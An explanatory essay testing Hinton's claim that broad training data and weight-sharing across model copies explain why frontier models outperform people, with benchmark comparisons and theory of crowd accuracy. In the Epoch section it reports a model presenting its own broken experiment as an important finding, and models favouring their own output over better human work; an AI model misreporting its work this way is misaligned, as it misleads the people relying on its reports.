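# Do web-scale data and learning shared across copies explain why frontier AI models outperform the average person?

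## The claim and the terms it uses

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can answer questions on more subjects than anyone could study in a lifetime. Geoffrey Hinton, a cognitive psychologist and computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the foundations of artificial intelligence, gives a well-known explanation with two causes. Developers train these models on text from millions of people. They also train many copies of a model at the same time, each on different text, and combine what the copies learn. A person can read only a small fraction of that text, and can pass on what they learned only by talking, writing or showing.

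*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton's abstract for a 2023 lecture at MIT, is the fullest short statement of the argument. Hinton argued that thousands of identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. That, he wrote, is why chatbots like GPT-4 and Gemini can "learn thousands of times more than any one person". The June 2025 abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* is more cautious, calling this pooling only "one reason" that large chatbots know so much more than any individual. Abstracts are too brief for their exact wording to bear much weight, but the difference is real, because the later wording allows for causes other than pooling.

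### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Hinton put their number at about a trillion in an article for legislators, PoliticsHome's *AI may soon outsmart humans* (2024). Nobody sets the weights by hand. Programmers write the rule by which the network learns, as Hinton explained in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), and the structure of the finished system comes from the data.

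The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words such as "un" or "ing". In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model gets a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The correct answer is the token that actually comes next in the document. Hinton told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that this is why language models could use so much data (Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*). Networks that recognise objects in pictures were held back until Fei-Fei Li built a database of millions of labelled images. Text doesn't need separate labels, so almost any text on the web can be used for training.

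Hinton illustrates learning with a network that has to decide whether a picture shows a bird. It starts with random weights, so its first answer is worthless, say 50% bird. One could change a single weight slightly, check a few hundred pictures to see whether the answers improved, keep the change if they did, and move on to the next weight. With a billion weights, this would take far too long. Backpropagation is faster because it sends the error at the output backwards through the network and computes, for all the weights at once, which way each should move. This set of directions is called the gradient. Each step along it is tiny and might aim to raise the network's estimate from 55% to 55.001%. The network's ability comes from an enormous number of these steps.

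A change that helps the network with one image may make it worse on others. Mounk suggested the example of a bird against a purple sunset, from which the network might learn that purple means bird. The computer therefore averages the gradient over a batch of a few hundred pictures before it changes the network. Learning on a single machine already involves averaging over different data, and pooling across copies spreads this averaging across many machines.

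Hinton also holds that a network can predict the next word really well only if it understands the text, for instance when the next word begins the answer to a question. Many people dispute the word "understand", but the explanation at issue here needs only the weaker claim that a network which gets good at continuing documents by chemists, tax lawyers and cooks must end up with some of what those people knew.

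### Copying, averaging and talking

The argument about copies starts from an ordinary fact about digital computers, which is that the same program runs in the same way on different machines. A model's weights are a list of numbers, so an engineer can duplicate them exactly. Suppose there are n copies, all with weights w. Each processes its own share of the data and computes its own gradient, g₁, g₂ and so on up to gₙ. The machines exchange these, take the average, and every copy makes the same small change:

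new w = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. All the copies are then identical again, and each has changed in response to data that only the others processed. Engineers call this data-parallel training. (Hinton sometimes speaks of averaging the weights and sometimes of averaging the changes. For copies that start out identical and take one step, the two come to the same thing.)

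In a June 2026 podcast interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average their connection strengths. Human teaching transfers far less information. A teacher cannot hand over connection strengths, which would be useless in a brain with different wiring, and has to use sentences, from which the pupil slowly works out how to change. Stellar Moments, a summary of one of Hinton's lectures, gives his estimate of roughly 100 bits per sentence. By these figures, one exchange between copies equals ten billion sentences, or about 1,600 years of uninterrupted talk at one sentence every five seconds.

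The same lecture also gave a more everyday example, in which a thousand students arrive at a university that offers a thousand courses. Each student takes one course, they keep sharing weights, and after a few years they all know the content of all thousand courses.

The arithmetic is striking, but it measures the number of bits exchanged, which is a poor guide to the knowledge gained. Copies exchange a trillion bits to change the model's predictions very slightly, and much of what one copy's gradient contains will duplicate what is in the others. Hinton's own figures are consistent with this. In the University of Bristol abstract, digital copies are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information, and in the lecture summary the figure is billions. Yet by his numbers the resulting chatbots know only thousands of times more than a person, so most of the advantage in bandwidth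 does not become an advantage in knowledge.

Hinton calls computation that can move between machines "immortal". Someone can save a model's weights, destroy all the hardware, and run the same model on new hardware built years later. His alternative, taken from biology, is "mortal" computation, in which a learning machine could run on very low-power analog parts and exploit the quirks of its own circuits, much as a brain does. This would save a great deal of energy and avoid the very precise manufacture that digital machines require. But the learned weights would work only in that one device, so the knowledge, as Hinton put it in 2022, "dies with the hardware".

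Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, defines the terms more formally. A computation is immortal if it can be assembled from a fixed set of reference operations, such as the instructions built into a type of processor, and mortal if it can't. Kleiner concedes that this defines mortal computation only by what it is not, and that Hinton's text could mean either an ordinary computation whose details no outsider knows or one that does something ordinary digital computation cannot. The argument about sharing works on either reading because it requires only that one brain's weights are no use to another. A younger mortal machine could still learn to imitate an older one's outputs, which is called distillation in digital models, but Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

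Backpropagation is a separate advantage from learning shared across copies, though accounts of the argument often combine the two. Hinton adds in the MIT abstract that digital machines can use this learning procedure, which scales much better than any yet found for analog hardware. A model with no copies, trained on one enormous computer, would have this advantage in full. Nobody knows how the brain gets its gradients or whether it uses anything like backpropagation.

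He suspects that it may not, because brains and models face different problems. In a StarTalk interview from February 2026, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that a brain has about a hundred trillion connections and lives for two or three billion seconds, while a large model has around 1% as many connections and "thousands of times more experience". Backpropagation is very good at packing a huge amount of experience into few connections, while a brain has connections to spare and has to learn as much as it can from each event. The "thousands of times" is probably a ratio of exposure, since trillions of training examples divided by a few billion seconds of life gives a number of about that size. This ratio counts one token and one second of waking life as one experience each, which overvalues tokens, and it doesn't measure how much each learner gets from an experience.

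These considerations changed Hinton's mind. He says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* that he had always believed making AI more like the brain would make it smarter, until he realised that digital systems had something "much better than our brains".

### Four claims in one

As an explanation of why frontier models outperform the average person, the argument bundles together claims that could be true or false separately:

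1. Frontier models do outperform the average person, on some definite range of tasks.
2. The breadth of their training data causes this.
3. The pooling of updates across copies causes this.
4. No other cause does most of the work.

The first has to be measured against a human baseline, which is the score of a specified group of people on the same test. It could be true even if Hinton were wrong about every cause.

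The second and third are hard to separate because, in practice, developers use many copies to get through a great deal of text in a tolerable time. But a single copy that worked through the same text in sequence, even over centuries, would have had the same data. Pooling may therefore explain why such models exist already, but fairly little about what they can do. Testing this requires changing either the data or the number of copies while holding the other fixed. The formula above does not determine how many copies can usefully learn together.

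Hinton himself names most of the rival explanations that bear on the fourth claim. Two are backpropagation and computing power. Looking back on the 1980s with Mounk, he said that neural networks had needed a million times as much data and computation, and he credited graphics chips as well as the web. A third is data that a system makes for itself. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, began by copying experts' moves and became far stronger than any of them by playing against itself. Hinton expects something similar from language models that reason. If a model derives a conclusion from claims it treats as true, and that conclusion contradicts another such claim, the model can learn from the error without any new text. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, quotes him telling a New York audience that language models can therefore "get hugely smarter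 without a lot more data". That is mostly a forecast, but he had said in February that he believed Google's Gemini was already starting to work this way. If so, part of what current models can do may come from neither web-scale data nor learning shared across copies.

### Three kinds of sharing

"Sharing" can refer to at least three processes. Hinton's argument is about training, when copies average their updates and the weights of every copy change together.

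Once a model is in use, each running copy, or instance, ordinarily keeps its weights fixed, so a correction that a user makes in one conversation has no effect on another person's. Experience from use can still spread if the developer chooses to collect records of it and train a later version on them. When Hinton says in the CEOInterviews excerpt that each copy will "benefit from the experience of all the others", he means the data that each copy processes before the averaging, not what chatbots might pick up from their millions of users.

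Instances can also pass messages to one another while they work on a task. In the Singju Post transcript, Hinton said that Microsoft made several copies of a model, assigned them different roles in diagnosing a patient, and had them talk to each other, and that the group did better than most doctors. This shows a use for copies, but it is a poor example of the mechanism in his argument, because no weights change and the copies communicate in sentences, which he considers slow when people use them. If a team of instances beats a single one, the reason is division of labour or second opinions, not the averaging of gradients.

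### Better than whom

Hinton also varies whom he compares AI with. Sometimes he has the average adult in mind, as when he wrote in PoliticsHome in 2024 that AI "already scores better on standard tests of creativity than most people". At other times he compares it with experts. In February 2026 he said current models could answer any question at the level of "a not very good expert who occasionally tells fibs", though in the same interview he rated AI above doctors at diagnosis. He also compares AI with "us", which could mean each of us or humanity as a whole, including its institutions and libraries.

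Statements of this last kind are nearly always predictions. According to the MIT abstract, digital intelligence "may soon be much more intelligent than us". In the Nobel Prize interview of December 2024, he gave even odds that AI would become smarter than people in four to 19 years. In May 2026, on the day an AI system resolved one of Paul Erdős's problems, he predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade, as Lichtenberg reports.

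His best-known line, about knowing thousands of times more than any one person, doesn't fit neatly into any of these comparisons. It compares models with everyone, including the most learned people, but only on how much they know. A model that performed like a mediocre expert in each of a thousand fields would know far more than any one person. It would outperform the average adult in almost all of those fields, since the average adult is an expert in one at most. But a strong specialist in any of the fields would outperform it, and it would know nothing that humanity didn't already know.

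Broad data would fairly easily account for a model like that, but on Hinton's own view it is doubtful that it could account for more. He said in the StarTalk interview that learning language from documents is very much like learning Go from the moves of experts, and that "you'll never get much better than the GO experts like that".

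## How frontier models compare with people on tests and at work

Researchers seldom compare models with the average adult. They usually want to know whether a model could do the work of a lawyer or a doctor, so they recruit lawyers and doctors. A model that does worse than these professionals may still do far better than everyone else, so the same score can look excellent or mediocre depending on the comparison group.

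In the best-known case, OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Eric Martínez, 2024) found that the score was near the 90th percentile when compared with February test takers in Illinois, many of whom had failed the previous July. The same score was below the 69th percentile among July test takers, at about the 62nd among people taking the exam for the first time, and at about the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 did better than only about 15% of those who passed. None of these groups represents the average adult, who hasn't studied law and would almost certainly fail.

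*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 published human baselines and found many shortcomings. It recommends that evaluators decide which population the sample represents, recruit enough people from it, give people and models the same questions under comparable conditions, and report how uncertain both scores are. Tools and pay also affect the comparison. A doctor without a textbook, or a crowd worker paid a flat fee, may score well below their ability, which makes the model look better relative to people than it is.

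### Knowledge and mathematics

Models overtook ordinary people on exam questions years ago. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tested both on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Online crowd workers scored 34.5%, where guessing would give 25%, and GPT-3, the leading language model of the day, scored 43.9%. The paper estimated that specialists would score about 90% in their own subjects, and GPT-4 nearly matched that in 2023 with 86.4%. Crowd workers aren't a random sample of adults and may not have tried very hard, but more effort would hardly have closed a gap of about fifty points with GPT-4 in subjects they had never studied.

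Looking things up doesn't help people very much either. For *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had specialists write graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, then gave them to people who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields. These people could use the whole web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question, but they scored 34%, compared with 65% for specialists in the right field. By the end of 2025, the best models scored above 90% on a vetted subset of the questions. This bears on Hinton's explanation because the non-specialists had access to much of the text the models learned from, but not the years they would have needed to learn from it.

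Humanity's Last Exam is harder still, with questions at the edge of academic knowledge written by specialists in many fields. The best model scored 8% when Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. The first scores were bound to be low because the organisers had removed questions that leading models of the time could answer, and Fable 5.2 had tools to help it. Still, a typical adult would get almost nothing right beyond lucky guesses, and a professor might do well on a few questions in one field and badly on the rest. Current models can handle more academic subjects than any one person.

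In mathematics, AI models are compared with people even further above the average adult. Google DeepMind announced in July 2025 that a version of its Gemini model had scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, under the contestants' time limits. That was enough for a gold medal, which about one contestant in ten won that year. The contestants are the best school-age mathematicians each country can find. AI systems have since settled problems that professional mathematicians had left open for decades.

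### Diagnosis

Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026, shows what happens to a human baseline when people get better tools. Its system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests, debate possible diagnoses and settle on one. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was 83% accurate on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

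Park (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reported that doctors without reference materials diagnosed only 22% of the 304 journal cases correctly. Textbooks and internet search therefore cut the system's advantage from nearly four to one to a little over two to one. In 2025, Microsoft had relied on the comparison with unaided doctors. In that version of the test, 21 American and British generalists with no search engine, textbook or colleague to consult got 19.9% right, while MAI-DxO got 85%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

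Even with books, the physicians were primary-care doctors and general internists working alone on cases that a hospital would pass to specialists or a team. The study did not measure how a team of specialists would do. The gap was smaller, though still wide, on the emergency cases, which are closer to a generalist's own work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients, and that Microsoft has started a study in a Boston hospital.

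Hinton also uses Microsoft's diagnostic work as his example of copies that talk to one another. Syzov (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that, by the study's own figures, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the panel arrangement added some more. Microsoft tried models from several companies and got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. So the ability of a single model probably accounts for most of the 83%.

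### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to a job than diagnosing a written case, which is still a kind of exam. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects are worth $144,000 in total and came from 358 verified freelancers. For each project, human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* calls this the automation rate.

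The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (The Decoder reports 16.1%), helped by better software around the model. In Anthropic's November results, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

By this measure the best model still does worse than the professional on about six projects in ten. A second freelancer who was just as good as the first would also do worse on some projects, so an equally good professional must score well below 100%, though nobody knows how far below without a second set of freelancers. Most people can't produce an architectural drawing or a 3D animation at all, and an adult picked at random would probably satisfy very few clients across the 240 projects, so the model is almost certainly far ahead of the average adult.

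Brand and Burnham (2026) warned in February, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, that projects of this sort are too well defined and self-contained to show whether AI could take over a whole profession. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, then tested models on its own staff's work, which was less neatly defined. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models in the October round attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would have, and a single attempt with no human help.

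In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when reviewers marked their work against what Epoch expects of its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The models did well on coding and data analysis and badly where the task called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

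In November Epoch published results for six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that, again, none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%, even though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to recycle existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

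The test puts the models at a disadvantage in two ways. They had one attempt, whereas an employee can revise a draft that falls short. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the average leaves out a job that Epoch has already partly automated. Even so, a second attempt wouldn't reliably fix the failures, since a model that can't distinguish a broken experiment from a discovery has no reason to try again. How well an average adult would plan AI experiments is unknown, but the result is unlikely to be better than Fable 5.2's.

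### Persuasion

Persuasion is the only area here where researchers compared models with both a representative group of adults and several kinds of expert on the same task. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these changes with those of participants who had chatted with ChatGPT about something unpolitical.

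| Persuaders | Recruitment and preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers, representative of the UK; £12 an hour and a small bonus for the top 10%; no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best from a tournament with 1,154 entrants; three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 from a UK fundraising firm; £140 an hour; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
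| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better at major international competitions; about eight hours of paid research; helped to choose the topics | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The selected laypeople and both groups of debaters also earned more the more persuasive they were relative to the AI, and every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. These incentives made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasiveness of each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, and none scored higher than the AI.

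The result was the same with real money. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and the AI increased them by 21.3%.

Much of the AI's lead came from typing speed. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the average number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. But the coached debaters had moved opinion about five points more than the random laypeople did, so an AI that equals them at human speed would presumably still beat most of the public.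 Its advantage over the average adult therefore seems to come from more than speed.

The number of claims persuaders made predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were bad at noticing which claims were false. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

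The lead over experts appears to be recent, although the older evidence comes from a different kind of contest. *This House Debates AI* tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, against 20 experienced debaters in Oxford-style debates. By the raters' verdicts, the model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth out of 21 participants.

### Unfamiliar games

Exams and policy arguments suit a system that has read a great deal. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to remove that advantage. It consists of 135 small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

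ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 around the idea that ordinary people can solve its games and AI can't. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes sessions with 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize paid them about $130 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and got the same information as the models. ARC Prize concluded that people can solve 100% of the games.

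That is true of people as a group but misleading about individuals. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that proved too hard, and a game counts as solvable if at least two testers beat it. In the published results for 25 of the games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. Scores also depend on how many actions a player needs, relative to the median player who completed the level. On that scale, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which is the relevant figure for comparing models with the average person.

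In the spring of 2026, frontier models scored far below people on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The models tended to mistake a new game for one in their training data, so the breadth of that data hurt their performance in these cases. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, even though it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

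OpenAI traced much of this to the software that connected the model to the games. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, also dropped the oldest moves. When its reasoning was kept and long histories were summarised, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, which was still below the average tester's. The change seems fair, since the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

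By September that had changed as well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets the model carry notes forward, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. With those features it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games used in these runs, so a comparison with the 48% is only approximate, but that hardly matters for a score of 99.9%. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, whereas a human tester cost about $13 per game. ARC Prize notes that, unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules and a definite goal.

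Models overtook the typical tester on ARC-AGI-3 within a few months, but they remain far behind people who have mastered a difficult game. Epoch had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of battles. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. On the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out this year and which models know much less about, Astra won 35% and the best players about 95%.

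### Physical control

The average adult looks strongest against frontier models in physical skill, but the evidence is limited. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, in which general-purpose models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That same month, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model made for robots, and reported that a humanoid running the company's models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

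Most adults could learn picking and packing in a morning, and a car maker would be dissatisfied with a new worker who dropped or misplaced one part in 25. The 96% result also comes from a proof of concept on a narrow job. The simulated humanoid is the fairer test of a frontier model's general ability, and the 61% result suggests a wide gap between the model and people if healthy adults do those tasks without thinking. These comparisons are judgments from everyday experience, because neither result comes with data from a sample of people doing the same tasks.

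### An uneven profile

Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship and writes about AI, calls this pattern "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes asking Fable to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering 35 major works. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the second was childish, and some of the confident readings of poems ignored what Auden had written about them. Mollick had to find every fault himself, though Fable corrected each one within minutes once he pointed it out. Epoch found a similar problem when the models it tested chose their own work over better work by people.

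Some of this unevenness is to be expected if models get their ability from text. They are strongest where people have written the knowledge down, and weaker where the work requires manual skill or judging when something is good enough. ARC-AGI-3 fits this explanation less well, because GPT-6 Astra learned to play its games even though no document explains how.

The table below compares the best models of late 2026 with the average person. "Measured" means researchers tested a lay group on the same task or a very similar one. "Inferred" means the verdict is based on how unlikely an untrained adult would be to succeed or fail at the task.

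| Task | Against the average adult | Against experts |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions across many subjects | Ahead (measured, with crowd workers) | Ahead of any one person in breadth; at or above specialists on many written tests |
| Competition and research mathematics | Ahead (inferred) | Ahead of nearly all contestants; has solved problems that defeated professionals |
| Diagnosing simulated patients | Ahead (inferred) | Ahead of generalists; not compared with specialist teams |
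| Freelance digital projects | Ahead on most (inferred) | Behind on about six in ten |
| Research and design work at Epoch AI | Probably ahead (inferred) | Behind the standard for employees |
| Persuasion by text | Ahead (measured, with a UK-representative sample) | Ahead at full speed; level with coached debaters at human speed |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games | Ahead since September 2026 (measured, with members of the public) | No expert group tested |
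| Slay the Spire at its hardest | Probably ahead (inferred) | Far behind the best players |
| Everyday physical tasks | Behind (inferred) | Behind (inferred) |

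## Why a model trained on many people's text can outperform each of them

A language model learns from the text of a great many people, and a crowd can sometimes give better answers than any of its members. The model may therefore outperform each of those people, even though pretraining improves it by making it better at predicting what people will write next. The argument against this is that a model that predicted perfectly would write exactly as people do, mistakes included, so it should be no better than they are. Hinton reasoned in this way when he said that copying Go experts' moves never makes a program much better than the experts.

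### A definition of outperforming the sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, state the problem mathematically. A model achieves transcendence if it scores higher than every one of the people or sources that produced its training data:

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ), over i = 1, …, k

Here k is the number of sources, which the paper calls experts even when they are weak. For a question x and a possible answer y, fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives that answer. A reward r(x, y) scores the answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and R(fᵢ) is expert i's average reward on a set of test questions. The right-hand side is the best expert's score. The model f̂ is the function that best predicts the experts' recorded answers, meaning the one with the lowest cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the answer an expert wrote.

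Zhang and colleagues assume that a randomly chosen expert answers each training question, with every expert equally likely, and that the supply of answers is unlimited. The best predictor is then the average of the experts' probabilities:

f̂(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)) / k

Drawing an answer from these probabilities is equivalent to picking an expert at random and copying their answer. The model's expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's score, as Proposition 1 of the paper states.

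A model may outperform the average adult without outperforming the people who wrote its training text. People who write about tax law presumably know more about it than most adults do, so a model that only matched the average writer on tax law would beat the average adult.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

Engineers can adjust how strongly a model favours its likeliest answers by setting a number called the temperature, τ. The usual method raises each answer's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Temperatures below 1 favour the likeliest answers, and as τ approaches 0 the model gives its top answer every time. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit.) By their Proposition 2, always giving the top answer beats the best expert if and only if sampling at every temperature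 below some threshold does too.

Suppose that 100 people answer a question with four options. Each person has a 40% chance of choosing the right answer and a 20% chance of choosing each of the three wrong ones. Most people get the question wrong, but the right answer is twice as common as any other. A model that has learned these probabilities exactly is right 40% of the time if it samples answers in proportion to them, and always right if it picks the most likely answer.

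Now suppose that 60 of the 100 people share a misconception and give the same wrong answer, while the other 40 are right. The average score is still 40%, and so is the score of an imitator that gives each answer as often as the people do. But the most common answer is now wrong, so an imitator that always gives it scores no better than those 60 people and worse than the other 40.

| Temperature | Model's accuracy when errors scatter (40% right; 20%, 20% and 20% wrong) | Model's accuracy when people share one error (40% right; 60% wrong) |
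|---|---|---|
| 1 (in proportion) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| Approaching 0 (likeliest answer) | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model give the most common answer more often without adding any knowledge, so it helps or hurts depending on whether that answer is right.

Propositions 3 and 4 describe two situations in which the most common answer is right. The first requires only one person. Someone who knows the answer but responds at random 80% of the time would produce the same split, with 40% of responses going to the right answer and 20% to each of the other three. As long as the rate of random answers is below 100%, the right answer remains the most common, and a low-temperature model trained on this person's answers makes fewer mistakes than the person does.

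In Proposition 4, each expert has mastered one subject and guesses at random in all the others. With 100 such experts and four answer options, one expert knows the answer to each question and the other 99 guess. The right answer gets 25.75% of the probability, and each wrong answer gets 24.75%. A model that always picks the most likely answer is right in every subject, so it beats every expert on any test that covers at least two subjects.

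### How large the crowd has to be

A lead of one percentage point is enough only because the theory assumes unlimited data. With a limited number of recorded answers, chance can put a wrong answer ahead, and it would take roughly 20,000 answers to the same question to clearly distinguish a one-point lead from chance.

This is a voting problem that the Marquis de Condorcet analysed in 1785. He proved that if voters choose independently between two options, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to any number of options, where the option with the most votes wins. The result holds even if voters are wrong more often than right, as long as each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one.

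How often the right answer wins depends heavily on the size of its lead. In the example of scattered errors, the right answer would be the most common of 100 recorded answers about 99% of the time. List and Goodin calculated that if each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct option and 30%, 20% and 10% chances of choosing the others, the correct option wins outright 87% of the time with 101 voters and 98% of the time with 301. If the chances are 26% for the correct option and 25%, 25% and 24% for the others, it wins only 48% of the time even with 1,001 voters.

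Web text states the capital of France many times, but most questions that people ask a chatbot may appear there rarely or never in the same words. The same problem arises in chess, where Zhang and colleagues tested their theory. After about 15 moves, a position is very unlikely to have occurred in any earlier game, so there are no recorded moves to count. A model trained on games can still play better than the players it learned from, as theirs sometimes did, if it treats similar positions alike and in effect pools the moves played in all of them. The theorems don't explain this pooling, because they assume that every test question can also occur in training and that the model can fit any function.

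### Mistakes that people share

More data can't correct an error that most writers share. If anything, it makes a model more likely to repeat the error, because in a larger sample the right answer is less likely to be the most common one by chance.

People can make the same mistakes without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of voters who decide in secret but have heard the same witness. Most of them are right if the witness is honest and wrong if the witness lies convincingly. A shared language, a shared method or a noisy room can have a similar effect. Once the theory allows for this, even a huge group can be wrong. In a yes-or-no case, the group's chance of being right approaches, as it grows, the probability that the evidence leads people towards the truth, plus half the probability that it leads them neither way.

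The same reasoning shows how common shared errors can be before a low-temperature imitator stops outperforming the people it imitates. Suppose people are right 40% of the time on every question. On some questions their wrong answers are scattered, and on the others the remaining 60% all give the same wrong answer. The imitator gets the first kind of question right and the second kind wrong, so it outperforms the people as long as fewer than 60% of the questions have a shared error.

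Writers on the web also share errors because they copy directly from one another. If a thousand pages repeat one newspaper's mistake, a model that learns from frequency counts one judgment a thousand times. Removing duplicate pages helps little when each writer has used different words.

Models seem vulnerable to this kind of error. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gives models prompts containing conflicting data tables, such as one from a government registry and two identical ones from the same social media user.

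*Whose Facts Win?* found that repetition swayed Google's Gemma models, and that telling them to consider credibility and repetition reduced this bias but did not remove it. The evidence is indirect because the repetition was in the prompt, not the training data.

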